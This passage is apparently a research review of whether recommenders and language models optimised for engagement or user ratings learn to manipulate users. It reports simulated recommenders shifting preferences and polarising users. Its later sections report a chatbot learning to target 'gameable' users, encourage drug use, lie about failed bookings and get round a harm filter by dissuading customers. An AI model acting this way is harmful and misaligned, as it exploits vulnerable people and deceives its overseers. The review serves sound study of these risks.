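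Zhang and Jiang left open one case, where the old system also reacted to history and the hidden state becomes apparent only over several later observations. Most feeds probably resemble this case. Zhang and Jiang conjectured that it was intractable, and *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proved it with a small example. An agent travels along one of two lanes that look the same. It can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. The reward at the end depends on the lane, and the only unknown is which lane the agent enters if its first move is to continue. Passing through any gate erases the evidence about that first move.

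The system that produced the log chose every action at least a sixth of the time and visited both lanes often. But only journeys without a gate are informative, and only about one in 22,000 journeys of 24 steps has no gate. Even the best possible method needs 43 logged journeys to pick the right answer 90 per cent of the time if each journey has 4 steps, and 143,982 if each has 24.

Jajoo's example is deliberately extreme, and real users do not have gates that wipe out their past. The example also assumes that the learner only has old logs. If the learner can run the policy and observe the results, seven journeys of any length are enough. A company that tests new recommenders on live traffic can therefore avoid the problem, provided someone has already thought of the policy to test.

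### What a network can borrow from similar users

The main advantage of approximation is that it lets a system learn about one user from others. Suppose that showing someone a provocative post adds an average of 0.2 clicks to the rest of the session, and that the number of clicks has a standard deviation of 4 across sessions. To estimate the effect with a standard error half its size, a system needs about 3,200 sessions with the post and 3,200 without. A table that estimates the effect separately for each of a million states would need that many sessions in each state, or 6.4 billion in total. A model that assumes the effect is the same for everyone needs only 6,400.

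A network falls somewhere in between. It can let the effect vary with combinations of numbers in the user embedding, so users with similar embeddings contribute to the same estimate. This goes some way towards solving the problem of measuring susceptibility. If millions of earlier users who scrolled fast late at night clicked more in the week after provocative videos, the network can predict the same of a new user who scrolls fast late at night. It doesn't have to experiment on that user first. (Whether the videos caused the clicks is another matter, as the agitated evenings showed.)

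François-Lavet and colleagues tested the benefit of pooling on 50 small, randomly generated problems with hidden states. Each learner received a fixed set of 2 to 5,000 recorded sessions. With little data, deep Q-learning lost less performance than a method that counted transitions between states in a table, and with plenty of data the two did equally well. Longer histories helped only when there was enough data; with few sessions, a learner that saw only the latest observation did better than one that saw the last three.

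*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general reason why a learner has to treat different histories alike. A learner can see only a finite number of the infinitely many possible histories, so it can learn to act nearly optimally on all of them only if its summary sorts them into a finite number of groups.

Pooling can also hide an effect. If provocative posts add 0.2 clicks for half the users in a group and remove 0.2 for the other half, the average effect is zero, and a network that gives both halves the same embedding can't learn to exploit either effect. Adding more users won't help, because the error comes from the shared embedding. François-Lavet and colleagues separate this error, which remains even with unlimited data, from the error due to having too little data. The ε bound concerns the error from the embedding.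 Pooling mainly reduces the error from limited data, so a platform with a billion users may have nearly eliminated that error and still have a large error from its embeddings.

### Making small advantages larger

Mladenov and colleagues also proposed dealing with small advantages by making the system commit to an action for several steps. Recommending Kale instead of Choc five times in a row may make a detectable difference even if doing so once does not.

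To see how much this helps, take a state in which the same action stays best for the next *k* steps, and compare repeating it with repeating a worse one. Each use of the worse action loses the advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> at that step, and a loss *i* steps away counts for γ<sup>i</sup> as much. The total loss is

$$A^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i A_i\right]$$

If the advantage is the same size *A* at every step, it comes out of the sum, and the rest is a geometric series:

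$$A^{(k)} = A\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}) = A\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, holding an action for five steps makes the advantage 4.9 times as large.

But the best action may change during those steps. Mladenov and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is smooth, meaning that the long-term value of any action changes by at most *L* from one step to the next. The best action's value can fall by *L* per step while another action's value rises by *L*, so an advantage of at least 2*kL* guarantees that the best action remains best for *k* steps. Where the advantage is smaller, the system will sometimes be stuck with the wrong action, which reduces the total long-term value by at most 2*kL*/(1 − γ).

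For five steps and a γ of 0.99, that penalty is 1,000*L*. The theorem guarantees a larger advantage than before only if *L* is below about 1/260 of the original advantage. *L* might be that small for a trait that takes months to shift, and Mladenov and colleagues cite field studies in which user behaviour changed that slowly. *L* is not that small in their chocolate-and-kale experiment, where one recommendation can change the value of the next by more than a unit of engagement.

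Holding actions fixed worked there anyway. With γ at 0.99 and noisy satisfaction readings, it nearly doubled the reward of the learned policies at best. Mladenov and colleagues suggest that the larger advantage was only part of the reason. During training, the system explored by choosing actions at random and then repeating them. A run of five Kales takes the user to levels of satisfaction that single random choices reach less often, so the learner also had better data. A gentler version, which penalized the system for changing its action, brought smaller gains, and too high a penalty did more harm than good.

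Ordinary engineering choices may unintentionally have a similar effect. If a platform refreshes a user's embedding once a day, they will probably see similar recommendations until the next refresh, so the log will contain long stretches of much the same treatment.

### Three routes to exploitation

How much this matters depends on how the exploitation arises. A one-step predictor may recommend content that appeals to people's weaknesses because it gets clicks. A long-horizon learner may change its users because doing so increases its later reward. Exploitation could also arise through slow selection, if a company keeps the versions of its system that do best in experiments and those happen to be the ones that exploit people.

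The argument that approximation makes exploitation harder barely applies to a one-step predictor. With γ at 0, the error bound falls from 100 to 0.01. The predictor doesn't bootstrap, and the log records the response to each item right away. Pooling, however, helps it as much as any other system. In the chocolate-and-kale model, when a user's satisfaction is 0.5, Choc has an immediate lead of 3 units, about fifteen times the long-term difference that noise easily hid. A one-step predictor would find this lead at once and show only Choc. It would earn about a fifth of the engagement that Kale, Kale, Choc earns and leave the user thoroughly dissatisfied.

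A system that fails to discover long-term influence therefore isn't necessarily safe. In this model, the long-horizon learner is the better of the two for the user, although it serves Kale in order to sell more Choc. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the long-horizon learner is the one that polarises people. Which model is closer to reality depends on how real users respond, which no theorem about learning can establish.

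Errors in the summary, unstable bootstrapping and logs without the right sequences all hinder the long-horizon learner. Pooling and holding actions fixed both help, but pooling doesn't fix an inadequate summary, and holding actions fixed comes with a guarantee only if users change slowly. Long-term influence that depends on a subtle, lasting trait of one person looks like the hardest thing for such a system to learn, while a crude effect that is similar across millions of people should be much easier.

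### Selection without foresight

Slow selection doesn't require an estimate of anyone's mental state. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a game in which a program plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so the program should ignore the later point and never cooperate. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always behaved this way.

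They then trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Now the programs often learned to cooperate, especially in large groups. Each copy was still trained to maximize only its present-round reward, but copies that happened to cooperate scored higher on average and so survived. In a simulated news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift faster and further, although it rewarded only accurate predictions of clicks. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection increased it, and only among the more accurate recommenders.

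In one variation, a program could fail the test without any selection. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to receive the delayed point as it cooperates again and wrongly credits the point to its latest action. A one-step recommender could make the same mistake. If it has shown someone provocative posts for weeks and these have made the person click more, it may attribute the extra clicks to the latest post and keep showing similar ones.

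A company's experiments with its recommender resemble the copying of successful programs, with each version as one copy. They are also an extreme case of holding an action fixed, because each user gets every recommendation from the same version. If each user sees 10,000 recommendations and γ is 0.9999, the formula above multiplies a constant advantage by about 6,300. Averaging over users removes much of the noise. With a million users per version, and a standard deviation in time spent on the app equal to the mean, a difference of half a per cent is 3.5 standard errors. A change to the ranking formula that makes people slightly more dependent on the app could win such a test without anyone knowing why.

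The length of the test then acts as the horizon. In the chocolate-and-kale model, a version that shows a new user only Choc stays ahead of one that shows Kale, Kale, Choc for the first 11 recommendations and falls behind at the twelfth. A company would keep the Choc-only version, which ruins satisfaction, if it stopped the test at ten recommendations, but would discard it if it waited until twenty. If the effects took months to appear, most of a test could pass before the difference showed.

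Selection also can't search through many policies, even at a company that runs thousands of tests a year, because a test between two versions shows only which one won, which is at most one bit of information. The company can choose only among versions its engineers have built, so selection is unlikely to produce an elaborate plan for provoking one particular person. However, the company could use tests to choose the discount factor of a long-horizon learner. If versions that plan further ahead keep winning, the company will adopt them, and the learner will take over the search for long-term influence, which it can tailor to each user.

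## Neural recommenders tested on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a table instead of a neural network, which might miss a profitable strategy. Other researchers have trained neural recommenders on simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their networks learned to shift users' hidden preferences, even when trained on an imperfect model of the users.

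### Preferences on a circle

In this simulation, each item and each user's preference is a direction on a circle. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they match, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the recommender chooses a feed *s*, which is a mix of items in certain proportions. A user with preference *u* then picks item *x* with probability

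$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

The number β measures how consistently simulated users choose what they like. At zero, they pick from the feed at random. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the preference itself, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. If a feed contained equal amounts of everything, average engagement per choice would be about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees. The recommender therefore gets nearly twice as much engagement from users at 270 degrees, though nothing in the simulation makes them better off. Most users start near 130 degrees, much closer to the lower-engagement peak.

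Preferences change because users form expectations about the feed. They expect each kind of content to appear in proportion to the cube of its present share, so if one kind appears three times as often as another, they expect it to be 27 times as common. They then tend to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy more easily, while giving some weight to what they like now. All users are equally flexible in this respect. They therefore have beliefs about the world, but only about what the feed will show.

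### Learning the users from their choices

Carroll and colleagues trained a second network, a small transformer, to model the users from their choices. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, 7,500 of them for training, and did not include the users' preferences. The transformer took the past feeds and choices as input and produced a probability distribution over the user's next preference. The choice formula turned this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusted the transformer to make the recorded choices more probable.

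The benchmark was an exact Bayesian calculation that used all the rules of the simulation, so no method could predict better. The transformer predicted preferences and choices almost as well. It also made good forecasts of how preferences would drift under a completely random recommender, which had not produced the training data.

However, the researchers helped the transformer considerably by giving it the formula that connects preferences to choices. Kleinberg and colleagues say that behavioural data cannot supply this kind of theory. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption almost unavoidable. When they gave the transformer a somewhat wrong formula, its predictions became worse but stayed near the benchmark.

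The log was also more varied than a real platform's would usually be. Half of it came from a recommender that chose at random from 72 kinds of feed, and the other half from one that showed a balanced feed four times out of five and a random one otherwise.

### Engagement and preference shift

The recommenders were neural networks with a memory, and they chose one of six feeds at each step. Carroll and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. The long-horizon version had a discount factor of 0.99, while the myopic version had a discount factor of zero and so counted only the next choice.

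To measure the shift in preferences, the researchers took the items each user had chosen and calculated how much engagement they would have produced under other preferences. One measure used the user's initial preferences. The other used the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which the researchers call "natural" preferences. A low score means that users ended up choosing things they would not otherwise have liked. The table shows totals per session, all measured on the true simulated users:

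| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, trained on true users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, trained on true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on learned user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Penalised long-horizon, trained on true users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Penalised long-horizon, trained on learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

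When the recommenders were trained on the true users, planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent. The long-horizon recommender moved users away from where they started and gathered them in one region of the circle. Its score of −0.08 means that, on balance, the items users chose would not have appealed to them at the start. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. This matters because most deployed recommenders still optimise engagement myopically, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

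Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They built in the peak at 270 degrees, so we can infer little about real platforms from the 31 per cent figure. The result does show that a neural network can find and use such an incentive.

It doesn't show that the network can infer a hidden state by itself, because the researchers gave the recommenders ready-made estimates of users' preferences to speed up training. They point out that these estimates don't change which policy is best. The estimates could still affect whether training finds that policy, since Mladenov and colleagues' learner failed when its readings of satisfaction were noisy.

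### When the model of the users is wrong

A platform can avoid experimenting on real people by training its recommender on a learned model of them. When Carroll and colleagues did this, true engagement fell from 7.49 to 6.40, and the recommender kept only about two-fifths of its lead over the myopic one. Yet it moved users further from their initial preferences, with a score of −1.24 instead of −0.08. The errors in the user model reduced engagement without reducing the recommender's influence on users' preferences.

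The researchers also used the learned model to evaluate each policy, and the results suggest a reason. The model predicted an engagement of only 5.58 for the policy that had been best on true users, far below the actual 7.49. For the policy trained inside the model, it predicted 6.49, close to the actual 6.40. During training, the model therefore undervalued the way of shifting users that produced the most engagement, and the recommender learned a different way, which the model valued accurately and which shifted users more.

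This is one comparison in one artificial world. The standard errors are below 0.1, but they measure variation among 1,000 simulated sessions, not among repeated trainings, which could well have produced different policies. Both recommenders were neural networks, so the comparison concerns an approximate model of the users, and we can't tell from it how a network would compare with a table.

An inaccurate user model is also a problem for auditors. The policy trained inside the learned model had a true score of −1.83 when judged by natural preferences, but the learned model estimated +1.48. An auditor relying on that estimate would have concluded that people were choosing things they would have liked anyway. The learned model still ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones.

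Current systems also use learned models of users in training. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned model of user engagement, which it describes as a useful stand-in for reward, not an oracle. *RecoMind* (2025) trains a recommender in a simulated environment before deploying it on a video streaming platform.

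### Penalising the shift

For the penalised version, Carroll and colleagues added both preference measures to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

The first term measures engagement under the user's current preferences. The second and third score the same item by the user's initial preferences and by those they would have developed naturally. The experiments weighted all three terms equally. A recommender can now earn the full reward only with items that suit all three sets of preferences.

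The penalty worked whether training used the true users or the learned model, but it reduced engagement. On true users, engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the myopic recommender's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues call engagement "slightly lower", but few companies would describe a loss of that size as slight. Adding the same penalty to the myopic recommender raised its engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This was a lucky side effect, because one-step training ignores effects on later engagement, and the researchers call the behaviour of such systems somewhat arbitrary.

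The two reference points, users' initial preferences and a random feed, are also debatable. The penalised recommender's choices suited users' initial preferences (a score of 6.21) better than the preferences they had by then (5.28). People often change for good reasons, and the researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. A random feed also differs from no feed, because in the simulation it too shifted users' preferences, mostly towards the peak at 80 degrees.

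### A network told to polarise

Sparr used a deep Q-network in a world of political news. A user's belief is a point on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and articles lie on the same scale. If an article is a distance *d* from the user's belief, the belief moves by an amount proportional to

$$d\,(1 - d^2)$$

An article attracts the user if it is less than 1 away and repels the user if it is further. Before other adjustments, an article at a distance of 1.5 repels the user nearly five times as strongly as any article can attract them. Each click also increases the user's engagement with the platform, which makes later articles more influential. Users who see too many articles they don't like eventually leave.

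The network's only input was the political category (one of seven) of each of the last 100 recommended articles and whether the user clicked on it, so it did not observe users' beliefs. Each recommendation has 14 possible outcomes, which makes about 4 × 10¹¹⁴ possible records of this length, far too many to store in a table.

Sparr trained three networks that differed only in which clicks earned a point, and compared them with two simple programs on the same 1,000 users:

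| Recommender | Clicks that earned a point | Click rate | Users who left | Users' beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No training | 0.17 | 100% | Little changed |
| Hand-written rule | No training | 0.61 | 20% | Seven narrow clusters |
| Ordinary network | All | 0.60 | 15% | Peaks near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Polarising network | Far left and far right | 0.59 | 18% | Near −0.8 and 0.8 |
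| Depolarising network | Lean left, centre and lean right | 0.51 | 23% | Near −0.25, 0 and 0.25 |

The polarising network first built up moderate users' engagement by showing them articles close to their own views, then showed them more extreme ones. It also showed some far-left articles to users who leaned right, which under the simulation's rule usually pushes them further right. Users in the centre were the hardest to move, and about half of them quit. Moving users towards the centre was harder than polarising them, presumably because the network could not use this repulsion from opposing views.

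The manipulation was deliberate, in that Sparr chose a reward that would be higher if the network changed people's views. But nobody programmed the steps, and the network learned a long sequence of them from clicks alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what such a network can learn, but it doesn't show what the network would learn from a reward that didn't favor extreme content.

Only the ordinary network is a test of implicit exploitation, and it did not push users towards extreme beliefs. Doing so would not have increased clicks, because the chance of a click in this simulation depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief. Extremists therefore click on extreme articles no more often than moderates click on moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, polarised users clicked more. The ordinary network did concentrate users' beliefs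 into clusters, but so did the hand-written rule, which repeats whichever category has the highest click rate. The clusters therefore don't show that the network had learned to change users' beliefs to get more clicks.

Sparr's simulated users have a feature called malleability, which is close to susceptibility. Sparr says it could be the same for everyone or vary, but does not report which option the experiments used. The thesis breaks down the results only by political position. Sparr suggests adding noise to the clicks and weakening the shifts in belief until manipulation is no longer feasible, which would directly test the obstacles in the previous section.

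### Hidden incentives and a changing audience

In earlier experiments, Krueger and colleagues studied when a program will act on an incentive that its training was supposed to hide. They distinguish an incentive that is present, because the behaviour would improve performance, from one that the training reveals to the learner.

Besides the cooperation game described earlier, the researchers used a simple prediction test. In every round, a program guesses two numbers that vary around zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can accept a larger error now to make its next task easier. Programs with ordinary training did not do this, but large groups often did once the researchers began copying successful programs.

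The appendix also makes plain Q-learning's failures in the cooperation game look less worrying. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 programs failed by continuing to cooperate, but only when the researchers fixed the starting state and gave the program an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting.

In one simulated news feed, a small neural network predicts which of ten kinds of article a visitor will click on. Each type of visitor becomes more interested in the kinds of article it is shown at the top of the feed. Types that like what they see also visit more often, so the others make up a smaller share of the audience. The network can therefore become more accurate without changing anyone's interests, if the types it predicts badly come to make up less of the audience. After a few hundred steps, the visitors were typically all of one type, and this happened faster when the more accurate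 networks were copied.

The network received each visitor's type as an input, so it did not have to infer anything hidden. More accurate networks were more dangerous in this setting, because copying increased the drift in interests only above an accuracy of 60 per cent. Below that, copying reduced the drift.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs among several copies of the world, so that a different program would collect any delayed benefit. This largely worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news feed. They believe the method is unsuitable there because the audiences in the copies become different over time, so what suits one may not suit another.

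### Users who can become addicted

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that is also a learning program. One part learns habits from past rewards, another plans ahead, and a weight sets the balance between them. A short visit to social media has a 50 per cent chance of turning into a long one, which may have unpleasant aftereffects. The researchers call a simulated user "addicted", in a non-clinical sense, if it too often chooses short-term reward over the best long-term option.

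The recommender is a bandit, a simple learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option, rather than a neural network. It gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. This was enough to produce mostly addicted behaviour in users for whom most content was addictive. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. The recommender benefited from a weakness that some users already had, without planning to make anyone dependent.

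In an earlier version of the model (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Benefits and Risks*), simulated users with accurate knowledge of their surroundings generally avoided addiction. Many more users became addicted when the researchers changed the simulation so that users could not discover the healthy state.

Livella and colleagues also tested a second module that earns points when the user stays away and loses them for prolonged use. At first this reduced addiction but led many users to quit altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, users more often settled into moderate use, and the researchers report that engagement did not decline.

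These users differ in impulsivity, and the recommender isn't given their level of impulsivity. But each simulation pairs one recommender with one user for 100,000 steps, so the recommender never learns which signs indicate impulsivity by comparing many users, as a platform with millions of users could.

### What later studies have tried

No deep-learning study since 2023 appears to have repeated the table-based experiment with users whose susceptibility varies and is hidden from the recommender. Several studies include part of this design:

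- *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) comes closest. Its long-horizon recommender sees a worker's initial health and trust, but not the worker's type or how strongly their health responds. However, its reward is for health and productivity, not engagement.
- *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) varies how strongly users resist change. As resistance increases, policies that take users' dynamics into account perform worse, because they have less influence over them. These policies start from a model of how users change and do not have to discover it from clicks.
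- Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, use reinforcement learning to steer a network of people towards chosen opinions. The learner is an outside propagandist who can see everyone's opinion, and the manipulation is deliberate.
- Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, simulated a recommender with 40,000 annotated news articles. Users soon saw more extreme content, but the result does not reveal whether the recommender gained anything by changing them.

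Realistic differences in susceptibility might come from real logs. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, used two collections of viewing records, one with about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They modelled how much a user likes a video as

$$\hat p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT$$

Here *C* is the logarithm of the time spent on the video and *T* is a weighted total of other viewing in the same session. A positive *w* means past viewing makes present viewing more rewarding, and the researchers interpret *w* as the strength of addiction. They found that *w* was positive in both collections. They then simulated users with individual patterns and found that more varied recommendations reduced the addictive behaviour.

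There are reasons to doubt that *w* measures addiction. The weights in *T* shrink by a factor of ten from one video to the next, so a single video accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. Someone who just feels like watching videos tonight will also watch several to the end, and this alone could make *w* positive. Xu and colleagues did not train a recommender to exploit their simulated users, but others could use such a population to train one.

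### What the missing experiment would need

Giving users different susceptibilities would not be enough. Suppose that everyone in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is a strong left user, and the recommender has this information. Half of them have a polarisation factor of 1.10 and the other half 1.01, like the two users compared earlier. For the first group, the best plan for a 30-article session is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, which gets about 18 clicks. For the second group, the best plan is to show only left-wing articles, which gets 12 clicks. A recommender that can tell the groups apart would average 15.0 clicks.

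A recommender that can't tell which users are susceptible would do best by provoking every user seven times, for an average of 14.3 clicks. Most of the gain therefore requires no knowledge of who is susceptible, so provoking users in this simulation would not show that a network can infer susceptibility.

If only one user in ten is susceptible, provoking every user seven times gets an average of 11.3 clicks, compared with 12 from provoking nobody. Even one provocation per user brings the average below 12. A recommender would gain only if it could identify the susceptible users, which would raise the average to 12.6. It could not identify them by showing each user a single right-wing article, because the click rate would then be 0.44 for susceptible users and 0.404 for others, a difference too small to detect in one session. The simulation would also have to give susceptible users some visible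 habit that a network could recognise, like the late-night scrolling in the previous section.

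## Language models trained on simulated user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the first direct test of whether a large neural network rewarded for users' approval learns to single out vulnerable users. The chatbot in the experiment did so even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Research on recommenders still lacks a similar experiment.

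### A therapist rewarded by ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation. It acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft, and as a booking assistant whose tool always failed in a way the customer couldn't see. It also advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful, and discussed politics with people who held strong views. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.

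The users' feedback also came from language models, mostly another copy of Llama, which rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

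When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Training the chatbot to imitate the best conversations instead gave similar results, but more slowly. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their bad habit, while the others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. In one conversation, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks a version trained with 10 per cent gameable users about taking a small amount to get through the week. The chatbot tells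 him to take it if its notes describe him as overly dependent on its guidance, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress.

Each therapy conversation in the main experiment consists of a single reply, so the chatbot gains nothing by changing the user and instead exploits a weakness the user already has. The second group serves much the same purpose as the companion test proposed earlier, because it shows how the same training leads the chatbot to treat users without that weakness.

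The advice conversations come closer to changing users, because they have two replies. Simulated users who took up the harmful habit enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. However, all the users in these conversations were gameable. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps.

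The measure of harm may exaggerate how selective the chatbot was. A language model rated the replies, and for milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. The same encouragement to an independent user would have counted as harmless. This can't explain the methamphetamine example, where the advice itself is different.

### How plainly users revealed their weakness

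In the main experiment, the chatbot received obvious cues about which users were gameable. Each conversation began with notes from supposed earlier sessions, which included the user's character traits. A gameable user might be "overly dependent on the chatbot therapist's guidance", while another user was independent and made their own decisions. The user's message usually contained hints too.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the result depended on such explicit descriptions. In these variations, half of all users were gameable:

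| What distinguished gameable users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| A message that made it fairly clear, without notes | Targeted them, and learned this faster than with the notes |
| A message that made it hard to tell, without notes | Struggled with one reply, but had no trouble with two |
| Only what they said later in the conversation | Harmful in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with others |
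| Notes showing that they liked red, while others liked blue | Targeted them, and learned this faster than with the trait notes |

The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habits of people who liked red, just because such people had rewarded it before. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may even slow this learning, since it can make a safety-trained model more careful.

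The variation in which users could be identified only from their later replies is the most like a feed, and in it the chatbot often misjudged which users were gameable. If it kept the same error rates when 2 per cent of users were gameable, only about 7 per cent of its harmful conversations would be with gameable users. It would upset 13 ordinary users for each gameable user it pleased, so further training would probably make it more cautious. The researchers also expect the error rates to depend on how common gameable users are. The 2 per cent result was obtained with plain cues, and the results with subtle cues came from a population in which gameable users were common.

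### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. When 2 per cent of the simulated users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests, because they contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

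The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking customers out of their trips instead. This happened even though GPT-4o-mini could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding errors was deceptive.

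*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests why such judges miss things. The researchers gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal and had customers mention a difficulty, such as being short of money. When asked whether a sales pitch exploited the difficulty, general-purpose models averaged at most 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79 per cent from the reply alone. But detectors trained without one of the four kinds of vulnerability had an AUROC of 73 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four.

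Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a hidden goal without training them to exploit anyone, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money worries to push it. The open models exploited customers who mentioned money trouble more often than those who said the opposite, by 10.4 percentage points after allowing for what the models did without a goal. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. Many models can therefore already use a stated weakness to persuade someone, and training on feedback may only need to give them an incentive to do so. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models, almost never pushed the hidden goal.

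### Training on feedback from real people

No later study appears to have repeated the 2 per cent experiment with real users' feedback, but companies have trained chatbots on such feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the hearts that people can attach to its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety.

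In a live test, the version with the strongest heart reward got 28 per cent more hearts, or about 280 more per million messages. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, and it also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals. The results show that rewarding hearts can change a chatbot's personality. They do not show that it leads the chatbot to target anyone, because Han and colleagues did not test whether it treated lonely or dependent users differently.

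In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new reward as one of several changes that together probably weakened the main check on flattery. ChatGPT's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases. Before the launch, most of the company's tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

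*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and the chatbot Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is a sixth of the smallest share of vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues report testing, though a person in crisis does not necessarily reward bad advice. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up was higher than average when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, but well below average when people had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret.

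These ratings do not automatically make a trained model worse. In the same study, a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, chose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. This neither substantially increased nor reduced harmful replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers decided against training directly on models of user signals, partly because these models rewarded flattery at the end of conversations. The developers use the models to help rank candidate replies instead.

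### Looking for the user inside the model

To treat users differently, a language model must represent some information about them internally. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on an earlier Llama model and could read users' demographic attributes from it with high accuracy, though the conversations were artificial. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that detected, with 100 per cent accuracy, which demographic group a user's introduction indicated or that it indicated none. However, the introductions that indicated a group all mentioned it explicitly.

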